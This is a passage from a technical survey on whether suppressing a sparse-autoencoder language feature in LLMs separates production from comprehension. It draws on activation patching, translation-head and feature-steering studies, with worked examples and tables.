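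Saldaña Ulloa compared the matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the start of a model with the one that turns vectors into logits at the end. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), their similarity in the Pythia models was between 0.23 and 0.35. Saldaña Ulloa describes the matrices as a "reading code" and a "writing code", but only by analogy. Their similarity is only weak evidence of whether the layers in between, where researchers suppress features, separate reading from writing.

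The paper concludes that no pair of scores taken from a model's output can isolate production or comprehension, but its arguments apply only to two scores computed from the same probabilities at the same point in a text.

Suppose a model reads a French passage and answers a question about it in English, then writes a story in French from a different prompt. The first score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to English words and the second on those it assigns to French words, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

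Saldaña Ulloa leaves two richer tests for future work. One would score longer model-generated texts against a reference. The other would use a model trained to have separate pathways for reading and writing, a separation that a valid test should detect. The existing results come only from small base models that were not trained to follow instructions.

Changing the prompt is another way to separate the two roles. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed the same poems back to the model, either after a reworded request for a poem or after a request to rate one. The probabilities of the poem's tokens shifted about 1.8 times as much when the model's role changed as when only the wording did, and four other models showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that a model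 predicts a text differently when the prompt presents it as something to judge. It doesn't measure how well the model understands the text, because the researchers never let the model give its rating.

Language models can behave differently in production and comprehension even when no feature has been suppressed. People resolve an ambiguous pronoun differently when they interpret a sentence than when they continue one. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in some models, more often in larger ones and only with certain prompts. A gap between production and comprehension scores therefore means little unless the experimenter also knows how large it was before the suppression.

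### How an output bias can look like a lost ability

In an invented example, a model has read a French passage about a dog and is about to name the animal in a French sentence. Its only candidate words are "chien" with a logit of 5, "chat" with 3 and the English word "dog" with 4. One edit subtracts 3 from the logits of both French words. Another subtracts 3 from the logit of "chien" alone.

| | Before | Both French words lowered | Only "chien" lowered |
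|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (chien, chat, dog) | 5, 3, 4 | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Word the model writes | chien | dog | dog |
| Loss on "chien" | 0.41 | 2.14 | 2.41 |
| Lead of "chien" over "chat" | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability of "chien" among the French words | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Lowering both French words leaves the model's preference for "chien" over "chat" unchanged, so it still favours the right animal when it has to choose in French, whereas lowering only "chien" makes it favour the wrong one. The output language and the loss barely distinguish the two edits. After either one, the model writes "dog" and the loss on "chien" is more than five times as high.

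On Saldaña Ulloa's scores, lowering both words damages production by 2 units but doesn't damage comprehension, because the change cancels out in $a - b$. A bias against French words therefore looks like a loss of production with comprehension intact. Lowering only "chien" damages both scores, which is the shared-term problem again.

The loss on a French word can be split into two parts:

$$-\ln P(\text{chien}) = -\ln P(\text{French}) - \ln P(\text{chien} \mid \text{French})$$

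The first part measures how unlikely the model is to use French at all, and the second measures how poorly it chooses among French words. When the edit makes both French words less likely, the first part rises from about 0.28 to 2.02 and the second stays at 0.13. Deng and colleagues reported only the total loss on French text, so their results do not show which part rose.

Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) applied this kind of bias to real models in the opposite direction. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, they added a positive constant to the logits of all tokens written in the target language's script. They proved that this does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two boosted tokens, and the same algebra holds for a negative constant.

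When Llama 3 8B was explicitly asked for summaries in Korean, 27% of its responses were in the wrong language. With boosting, the share fell to 10%, and the summaries' overlap with reference summaries rose slightly. Boosting is applied after the model computes its logits, so it cannot improve the model's reading of the article. The output language can therefore change substantially without any change in how the model processes the text it is given.

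### Does the French result survive?

A comprehension test answered in English or with a single letter avoids several of these problems. Its correct answer is a different token from the French word in the production test, so the two scores share no log-probability. The subset argument does not apply either, since a model could write good French and still pick the wrong letter. A bias against French words also does not change the ranking of A, B, C and D, so the test can still detect spared comprehension.

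The writing test may still simply be easier to fail. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces this objection to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955 and quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, nobody concludes that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder to read. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same caution to artificial networks.

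Direct evidence shows that production is the more demanding test for language models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) gave models the same reasoning problems in two formats. They either had the model generate the answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to fixed options. Both formats draw on the same next-token probabilities, but models did worse when generating the answer, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

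A model with a suppressed feature might behave like one of these weaker models. If so, suppression would widen the gap between generating and choosing even if it weakened only a single ability that both tests require. This is an extrapolation, because Hu and Frank compared models of different sizes and at different stages of training, not damaged ones, but it is still a serious alternative to the French study's conclusion. A model with badly damaged French could also still answer many reading questions, because French shares many words with English and a news item contains names and numbers.

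### Controls that would help

The most direct remedy is to make the tests equally hard. An experimenter could use the same passages and questions in both, with short written answers. The reading test would use a French passage and an English answer, and the writing test would use the reverse. Before suppressing the French feature, the experimenter could add random noise to the residual stream and adjust the questions until the noise lowered both scores equally.

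If the comprehension test has to be multiple choice, more plausible wrong answers can make it harder. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at generating answers than at choosing them, and suggest this was because the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

Testing a range of suppression strengths would show whether comprehension is spared or only fails at higher strengths. In the three-word example, subtracting 0.9 from both French words leaves the output unchanged and subtracting 1.1 switches it to English, although the edits are almost the same size. Continuous scores reveal gradual damage better. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Farrell and colleagues plotted the logits of all four answer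 letters against the clamp value for one question. A similar plot for French reading questions would show whether the right answer's logit was falling relative to the others before accuracy fell.

Suppressing the feature at several strengths also makes it possible to compare the production and comprehension scores with each other. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, showed that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking for two scores that rise together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. If both scores depend on a single resource, and more of it never lowers either score, they should never move in opposite directions.

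Suppressing random features would show how much of the effect is specific to French. These features should be active about as often and as strongly as the French one, since suppressing a rarely active feature would do little. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used such a control for 26 features linked to a model correcting itself while being steered. Ablating them lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random features raised it to 4.2%. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) likewise compares targeted damage to Gemma 3 1B with random damage of the same extent. If suppressing random features also stopped a model from writing French without changing its reading scores, the French result would mostly show that writing is easier to disrupt than reading.

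Sorting the vocabulary by language is hard because French and English share an alphabet and many tokens, which Ukarapol and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. An experimenter could instead have the model score complete French sentences, only one of which fits the passage. Because every option is in French, this would separate a bias against the language from a loss of meaning. If the model still scores the right sentence highest after suppression, it has kept the relevant knowledge, even if it would never write that sentence unprompted.

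A model that stops writing French when a feature is suppressed may still be able to write it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, looked at points where Qwen3-8B was liable to slip into the wrong language. A token in the right language was among its top three choices 99.29% of the time. Blocking tokens from unwanted languages greatly reduced the slips without harming task performance. An experimenter could suppress the French feature and block clearly non-French words in the same way. If the model then wrote sensible French, suppression would have removed its propensity to write French but not its capability.

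The strongest evidence would be the reverse dissociation, in which an edit destroys French reading but leaves French writing intact. The standard example in people, according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests artificial networks in this way. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to judge either motion or colour, removed the part of the activity associated with one task at a time, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

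Davies, following Shallice, requires two edits to show a crossover, in which the first edit leaves reading better than the second does, and the second leaves writing better than the first does. Suppose instead that mild suppression leaves a model with a reading score of 95 and a writing score of 60, and strong suppression leaves it with 10 and 30. The model reads better than it writes after mild suppression and writes better than it reads after strong suppression, but both scores are lower after strong suppression. Damage to a single mechanism could produce this result if reading held up under mild damage and collapsed under strong damage.

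The edit also has to apply to the same kinds of tokens in both tests. Otherwise the reverse dissociation is trivial to produce, since deleting the passage from the prompt would ruin a model's reading score without affecting its ability to write French. A search through thousands of features would also turn up some extreme cases by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism and attributed them to the extremes of ordinary variation in performance. Any candidate feature would therefore need a second test on new passages.

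Reading and writing French could rely on partly separate mechanisms even if researchers find no edit that stops a model from reading French but leaves its writing intact. A model takes each French word it writes as input for the next, so an edit that stopped it from reading French would probably spoil its French writing within a sentence. Writing may require everything that reading does, plus a further step that selects French words. If so, suppressing that step would stop the model from writing French and leave its reading intact, but no edit could do the reverse.

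## Where a model chooses its output language and where it holds content

If writing French takes everything that reading French does plus a step that selects French words, researchers should be able to find that step in the network. They have looked for it with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. The resulting change in the output shows what information the copied activity carried. The results mostly support the idea that a model represents what it is about to write separately from which language it will use. They give less support to the idea that a single SAE feature controls the language.

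### Meaning shared between languages

Early evidence came from the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied it to simple multilingual tasks and found that the middle layers gave the English word for the answer a higher probability than the target-language word, while later layers did the reverse. This pattern appeared even when neither the input nor the output was English. The model might translate everything into English internally, or it might use concepts that belong to no language but lie close to English words. The logit lens cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only reads the model's activity and does not change it.

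In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B translate the German word for "book" into Italian and, in a separate prompt, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "limone", the Italian for lemon, and from about layer 17 it wrote "libro", the Italian for book. At that token, the output language therefore appears in earlier layers than the word's meaning, and for a few layers one can change the language without changing the meaning.

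They also averaged the vectors for one concept across prompts in several languages and inserted the average where the model reads the word to be translated. The model translated the average better than a vector from a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. The model also defined the averaged concept about as well as when it had the word itself. Six other models, including Gemma 2 2B, also translated averaged concepts successfully. The concepts were all very simple, so the experiment provides little evidence about words with no close equivalent in other languages.

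When models recall facts, meaning can come before language, according to Dumas and colleagues' account of *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the English and target-language answers first rise together in the model's ranking of possible words, and the English answer falls back only later.

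Grammar seems to be partly shared across languages as well. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also trained small classifiers to recognise number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties from that layer's activity in 23 languages. For some properties, up to half of the most influential features were the same across languages. Suppressing the features shared by at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which is close to chance.

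If a model processes French largely with features it also uses for Spanish and German, suppressing a feature that responds only to French would leave most of that processing intact. The model would still understand French because the experimenter had chosen a feature that contributes little to comprehension. But a classifier's accuracy measures what information a layer contains, and the model may not need all of that information to understand a sentence.

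### Successful and failed translations of the same sentence

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended activation patching to whole sentences. Their main model was the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. Since the content is the same, copying activity from the successful run into the failed one shows what the failed run was missing.

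Of the 22 pairs of translation directions, seven had the same target language in both runs, so any improvement had to come from content. Nine had the same source but different targets, such as English to Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and English to Swedish, which isolates the choice of language. In the other six, both the source and the target differed.

Each prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers changed the vector at that colon, in one layer, and only while the model computed the first token of its answer. The five examples in the original target language stayed in place. They compared four donors, meaning four sources for the new vector:

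| Donor | New vector | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | from the successful run on the same sentence | language and the right content |
| Shuffled | from a successful run on a different sentence | language and the wrong content |
| Mean | average of all the successful runs | language, without any one sentence's content |
| Mean-difference | the failed run's own vector, plus the average successful vector minus the average failed one | language, as a single added direction |

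An effect that is the same for all four donors cannot depend on the content of the sentence. If the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, the matched donor has supplied content.

### English first, then content, then the target language

Patching before layer 15 of 34 had almost no effect. In the six pairs where only the successful run translated into English, patching at layer 15 raised similarity to the correct English translation by 6–8 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference, while patching at layer 16 raised it by 28–32 points. This jump occurred with all four donors, and the matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16. At that layer, the vector carries a signal for English but no detectable information about the particular sentence.

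Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In the pairs with the same target language, patching there raised chrF++ by 1.8 points with the matched donor and lowered it by 2.4 with the shuffled one. The gain is small, but a vector from the wrong sentence should lower the score if it has begun to carry content.

A reading test gave a much clearer result. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark with the same passages in many languages, and kept those the model got wrong in one language and right in another. With the matched donor, accuracy was 22% when they patched at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy stayed close to chance, at 26% and 24%.

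In this test, "content" may mean only which option is right. At layer 17, the patched run gave the same answer as the successful run 80% of the time, up from 30% one layer earlier. The model must have done much of the reading before that layer, at the tokens of the passage and the question. The order of events describes when information reaches the last token of the prompt, so it does not mean that the model picks a language before it understands the text.

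Most other target languages emerged only at layers 22 to 24, and patching changed the output less often. Chinese replaced Khmer in up to 44% of outputs, Swedish replaced Nynorsk in 12%, and Russian replaced Ukrainian in 8%. The logit lens results were similar. When the model translated from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters was at most 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When it translated into Nynorsk, the probability of common English words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. English apparently becomes more likely for several layers before the model switches to Nynorsk.

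The same order appeared in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English default | layer 16 | layer 18 | layer 13 |
| Content | layer 17 | layer 19 | layer 14 |
| Specific target language | layer 24 | layer 28 | layer 24 |
| Reading accuracy, matched donor, final layer | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Reading accuracy, shuffled donor, final layer | 27% | 25% | 23% |

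The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already has a slight advantage at layer 13.

By layer 17, the last token has most of what the model needs for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing a French feature at layer 22 or 29 therefore seems too late to affect comprehension and could hardly lower the score. Of the four layers that Google DeepMind recommends for steering this model, only layer 9 comes clearly before layer 17.

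### Separate attention heads for meaning and language

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads that supply each kind of information. They gave models five example translations and corrupted them in one of two ways. Using a mixture of target languages removed the information about which language to write in, and replacing the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language removed the requirement to preserve meaning. They then restored one attention head at a time to see which ones repaired the damage.

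In Gemma 3 12B, fewer than 1% of the attention heads mattered much, and those that carry the target language were mostly different from those that carry meaning. When the researchers silenced the 1% of heads that most strongly carry the target language, the model could no longer keep to that language when translating out of English, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English, and quality declined more gradually. Silencing the heads that carry meaning made quality fall steeply when translating into English and gradually when translating out of it.

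Silencing the language heads roughly reproduces the French result, using heads instead of a feature and averaging over ten languages. The model's ability to write the other language collapses first. Its ability to read that language, which it needs for translating into English, declines more slowly, but the translations into English did get worse.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) found a cleaner split between content and language in Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text. The model had to name a shape in a picture in English, German, French or Chinese. The experiment replaced the output of some attention heads with their output from a run with a different picture and language. Replacing the output of 32 heads that read the image changed the shape in 82% of cases and never changed the language. Replacing the output of 16 other heads changed the language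 in 95% of cases and never brought over the other picture's shape. This is a double dissociation between the content of an answer and its language, but because the content came from a picture, the experiment does not test whether the model can read a language that it no longer writes.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the same language heads carry the output language for French, German, Italian and Spanish, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their outputs differ by language. For English-to-French translation, Lasnier and colleagues converted the top language head's output into tokens, and the list included "French", "Québec" and "pour". A French SAE feature may pick up what such a shared head writes when the target is French. Suppressing the feature would then remove the signal for French, but the head could still signal Spanish. Nobody has tested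 this for the French study's feature.

### A few features do not switch the language

Qian and Scherrer also tested whether SAE features could reproduce the switch to English. They first measured how much of the relevant direction the features capture. Let $r$ be the average successful vector minus the average failed one, and let the columns of $X_k$ be the directions of $k$ top-ranked features. Then

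$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\,\lVert r - X_k\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

where $\beta$ contains whatever weights give the best fit. A value of 1 means that the features can rebuild $r$ exactly. With 50 features, $R^2$ was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore fit worst in the layers where the switch happens, and using 100 features raised the value at layer 15 only to 0.54.

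The researchers checked by hand which texts activated each candidate feature and kept 3 to 7 per layer. They zero-ablated the features of the original target language, added the features of English, or did both. The share of outputs in English stayed between 0 and 5%, the same as without any intervention. Making the feature edits four times as strong or using a smaller dictionary did not help. At the same layer, the matched, mean and mean-difference donor vectors put 76–97% of outputs into English. In Qwen, the full vectors switched 50–79% of outputs, while the feature edits switched almost none. The researchers did not run the test in Llama because its SAE reconstructed the vector too poorly.

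This is strong evidence that no small set of easily named features controls the switch to English at the last token, though the SAE may still contain the information. Fifty features with ideal weights rebuild only about half of $r$, so a few features without ideal weights should capture less.

Another experiment suggests that the signal is spread over many features. At layer 16, the researchers removed all sentence-specific features from the matched donor. The output still switched to English, and its quality improved by 4.6 chrF++ points. Removing the same number of active features at random left fewer outputs in English in all six pairs. From layer 17 on, removing the sentence-specific features lowered quality, by 18.5 points at layer 28. Features at this token can therefore affect the output, and some of them carry content.

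The reconstruction error may also hold part of the language signal. In Gemma, the error was only 4–10% as long as the vector, but it could still be large relative to the distance between the average successful and failed vectors. For example, if the vector has length 100, the error has length 8, and the two averages are 20 apart, the error is 40% as long as that distance. The error was 27–55% as long as the vector in Qwen and 45–74% in Llama, so the feature results for those models are much less informative.

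At layers 24 and 25, fifty features captured 91–95% of the difference between closely related languages (Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian), yet suppressing or adding features did not switch the language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a language signal can be sparse without having a causal effect at the same token. However, the full matched vector switched only 6–7% of these outputs, compared with 0–3% without intervention, so there was almost no effect for the features to reproduce. Later layers may recover the target language from examples elsewhere in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer also warn that a signal with no effect at one token and one layer may be carried by other tokens or need an edit at several layers.

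### Why one French feature might still be enough

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one feature was enough to stop Gemma 3 from writing French. The two results may be compatible, but the explanations that follow are conjecture without more details of the French study.

The choice of tokens is probably the most important difference. Qian and Scherrer changed one token, once, and the model generated the rest of its answer normally. Experimenters usually suppress a feature at every token the model generates. If the French study did this, its edit could push the model out of French at every new word.

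Stopping a model from writing French is also easier than making it write English. An intervention only has to make French words less probable than some alternative, usually English words. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) reports that, under weak prompting, models give English words more probability than Hindi, Spanish, French or German ones in the first few tokens of an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of Qian and Scherrer's interventions only removed the features of the original target language, and the model did not switch to English. Their prompts contained five examples in the original target language, which would have made the model more likely to keep using it. The French study may have used prompts without such examples.

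Depth may also matter. Chou and colleagues switched Gemma 2 9B into French with a single feature, which worked best in layers at 69–86% of the model's depth. Gemma 3 4B settles on a specific target language at about 71% of its depth. The switch to English that Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce with features happens earlier, at about 47%. A single French feature might therefore control the output late in the network even if no single feature does so in the middle.

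Qian and Scherrer also did not test French. German, which like French is a high-resource language in the Latin script, seems to have switched early, as English did, so the late stage may not apply to French. They used the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model, while the French study may have used another size or an instruction-tuned version. Suppressing Qian and Scherrer's hand-checked features at every generated token, on prompts without examples, would test whether the choice of tokens and prompts explains the disagreement.

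### Features that start a translation

Some single features affect whether a model translates. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, searched Gemma 2 2B for features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts and whose effects on the residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction. This reduced 1,004 candidates to 45. Amplifying one of them cut the share of unfaithful English-to-Chinese translations from 19% to 10%. "Unfaithful" here includes answers in the wrong language, empty answers and refusals. Zero-ablating the selected features in layer 25 raised the unfaithful share by 48 percentage points. Wu and colleagues describe the features both as starting the translation and as a core part of the model's ability to translate.

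All their tests used English prompts and English source texts. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* repeated the search in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B with other language combinations, including Chinese-to-Japanese translation with instructions in Chinese. By coincidence, 22 features turned up in all four settings in each model. Only one feature per model consistently improved translation when amplified and harmed it when suppressed.

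In Gemma 2, doubling that feature's activation at the last prompt token raised COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, in all 23 settings tested, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Setting the activation to zero lowered COMET in all 23, by 0.5 to 8.9 points. In Gemma 3, amplifying the feature raised COMET in 22 settings, by up to 2.5 points, and suppressing it lowered the score in 22, by up to 5.0 points.

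The rejected features show why a suppression test alone is not enough. Suppressing one Gemma 3 feature in layer 12 lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than suppressing the successful one, but amplifying it also lowered COMET. This feature may matter to the model in general rather than to translation in particular. Suppressing a feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 lowered quality by 9 to 12 points when the model translated into Chinese or Japanese but raised it by 3 when it translated into English. Doubling the feature lowered quality into English by 20 points. The feature may push the output away from English. If so, a single feature at a single token can influence the output language after all.

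As with French, the question is whether the successful features carry the ability to translate or only start the task. The published examples suggest that they only start it. With the Gemma 2 feature suppressed, the model accurately described an English news item about strikes in Germany in one English sentence but didn't translate it. Given an informal text, it first wrote some irrelevant English, then translated the text into Chinese almost as it had without the suppression.

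The averages give a rough check on whether suppression only makes the model fail to start in the right language more often. If so, the extra outputs in the wrong language should account for the whole fall in COMET. For English to Chinese in Gemma 2, such outputs rose by 17.3 percentage points and COMET fell by 5.85 points, so each extra failure would have to lower that output's score by $5.85 / 0.173 \approx 34$ points on average.

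| Model | Translation (prompt language) | Extra wrong-language outputs, percentage points | Fall in COMET | Implied cost of each extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | English to Chinese (English) | 17.3 | 5.85 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 | Chinese to English (Chinese) | 1.4 | 0.49 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 | Chinese to Japanese (English) | 15.3 | 4.79 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 | Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | 11.8 | 3.96 | 34 |
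| Gemma 3 | English to Chinese (English) | 7.8 | 3.29 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese to English (Chinese) | 3.1 | 3.49 | 113 |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese to Japanese (English) | 4.6 | 4.15 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese to Japanese (Chinese) | 3.7 | 3.78 | 102 |

In Gemma 2, the implied score loss per failure is nearly constant, as expected if the feature only starts the task. In Gemma 3, three of the four implied losses exceed the model's average score of 76 to 78 in those settings, so complete failures alone could not plausibly account for them. Suppression must also have lowered the scores of outputs still in the right language. Those translations may have been worse, or the model may have added commentary in the target language, which a language classifier would not detect.

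A direct test would be to suppress the feature and give the model the first few words of a correct translation. If the model then finished the translation as well as usual, the feature would only start the task. If the quality fell, the feature would also contribute to translating.

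## Features that detect something and features that make the model say it

Whether suppressing a feature impairs comprehension may depend mostly on what the feature does. Suppressing a feature that detects French could remove information that later layers use to read it, but suppressing one that only promotes French words should affect writing and little else.

### Scoring the two roles

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls features that detect something in the text input features and features that make the model say it output features. It scores each SAE feature for both roles. Both scores use a list, $\ell$, of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, which comes from applying the logit lens to the direction as if it were the vector at the last layer.

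For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most activating token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A score of 1 means that the feature promotes exactly the tokens it responds to.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

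$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

A layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

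Arad and colleagues point out that the model wrote "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". A few features that score high in both roles have a similar effect: amplifying one whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses". Input features can therefore change the output, apparently by changing what later layers treat as the text so far. If suppressing an input feature has the opposite effect, it could hide part of the text from later layers.

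Features that detect something and features that make the model say it occur at different depths. In 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high and output scores were near zero in the first half of the network. The pattern was reversed in the last third. If the French study used one of the later layers that Google DeepMind recommends, at 65% or 85% of the model's depth, its feature was probably closer to an output feature, and it would be unsurprising that suppressing it left comprehension intact.

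Features in the middle layers scored low in both roles, but neither score tests whether the model needs a feature to understand a text. A feature that helps the model work out who did what to whom may not correspond to any particular words, and would then score near zero on both measures. The output score also comes from amplifying a feature in a prompt where it may normally be inactive, so it doesn't show what suppressing that feature would do elsewhere.

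### A clear label is a poor guide to the effect

The output score helps find features that work for steering. AxBench, a steering benchmark, rates outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they contain the intended concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. SAE features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B originally averaged 0.19 and 0.14. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the averages rose to 0.55 and 0.47, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement.

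Only part of this gain came from selecting features. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without selection, they got 0.29 and 0.39, so selection improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07 in both.

SAEs whose features are easier to describe tend to be only slightly better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe features and then use the descriptions to predict which texts activate them. The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time.

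When Wang and colleagues kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they do not rule out a stronger relationship among the features of a single SAE.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained SAEs on text in which the researchers controlled how often concepts such as tense and sentiment occurred together. Each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but steering a feature generally affected many concepts. Suppressing a feature that is active only on French text could therefore affect more than French.

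This complicates one of the tests suggested earlier, in which an experimenter suppresses more and more French features until comprehension fails. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering doesn't improve steadily as researchers add more of the top-ranked features, because many of them have little effect or the opposite effect. If the same is true of suppression, suppressing a long list of French features could leave comprehension intact because most of them do very little.

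### One feature, many effects

Even when suppressing a feature has a large effect, the effect may not be the same from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in many different prompts and compared the changes in the logits. For prompt $c$, let $\bar h$ be the SAE's reconstruction of the vector, $a$ the feature's activation and $d$ its direction. Let $\phi_c$ stand for the rest of the model, which turns the vector into logits. The effect of removing the feature is

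$$\Delta_c = \phi_c(\bar h - a\,d) - \phi_c(\bar h)$$

Because both runs start from the reconstruction, the reconstruction error cannot account for the difference between them.

The edit always moves the vector along $d$, but later layers respond to that movement differently depending on the rest of the prompt. To measure how much the effects agree, Hoang and colleagues scale each one to length one, which gives $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the similarity of all pairs:

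$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value of 1 means removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction, and only the size of the change varies. A value near 0 means the changes have no common direction. When the value is low, Hoang and colleagues check for other patterns, such as a few clusters of similar effects or effects confined to a few dimensions. They classify an effect without a compact pattern as diffuse, and some features fit none of their categories.

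Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. When the word is "apple", removing the feature lowers the logit for "apple" by 3. When the word is "car", removing it lowers the logit for "car" by 3. As changes to the logits for "apple" and "car", these effects are $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$, and their similarity is 0. Removing the feature impairs copying in both prompts, but no fixed change to the logits would reproduce both effects.

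Hoang and colleagues call such features *pointer-like*, because they support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. Their *value-like* features instead carry a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country. To find pointer-like features, they looked for features active in at least 90% of the prompts for a task, then removed them all at the last token. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activity. The table gives the results for one of their three SAE designs, using only questions the model originally answered correctly.

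| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translate a word, following examples | 14 | 73% | 98% |

The selected features matter for these tasks, but their effects on the logits had almost no common structure. Across all designs and tasks, Hoang and colleagues made 239 selections, with some features selected for more than one task. In 159 cases, the effect fit none of the study's categories. Of the other 80 effects, 74 were diffuse, three had a single direction and three were confined to a few dimensions. None of the 57 selections for translation had a structured effect.

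Value-like features had somewhat more regular effects. Depending on the SAE design, 14 to 36% of those with enough data had effects that were confined to a few dimensions or had a similar low-dimensional pattern. But only 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single direction. For example, removing a feature for France could make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another.

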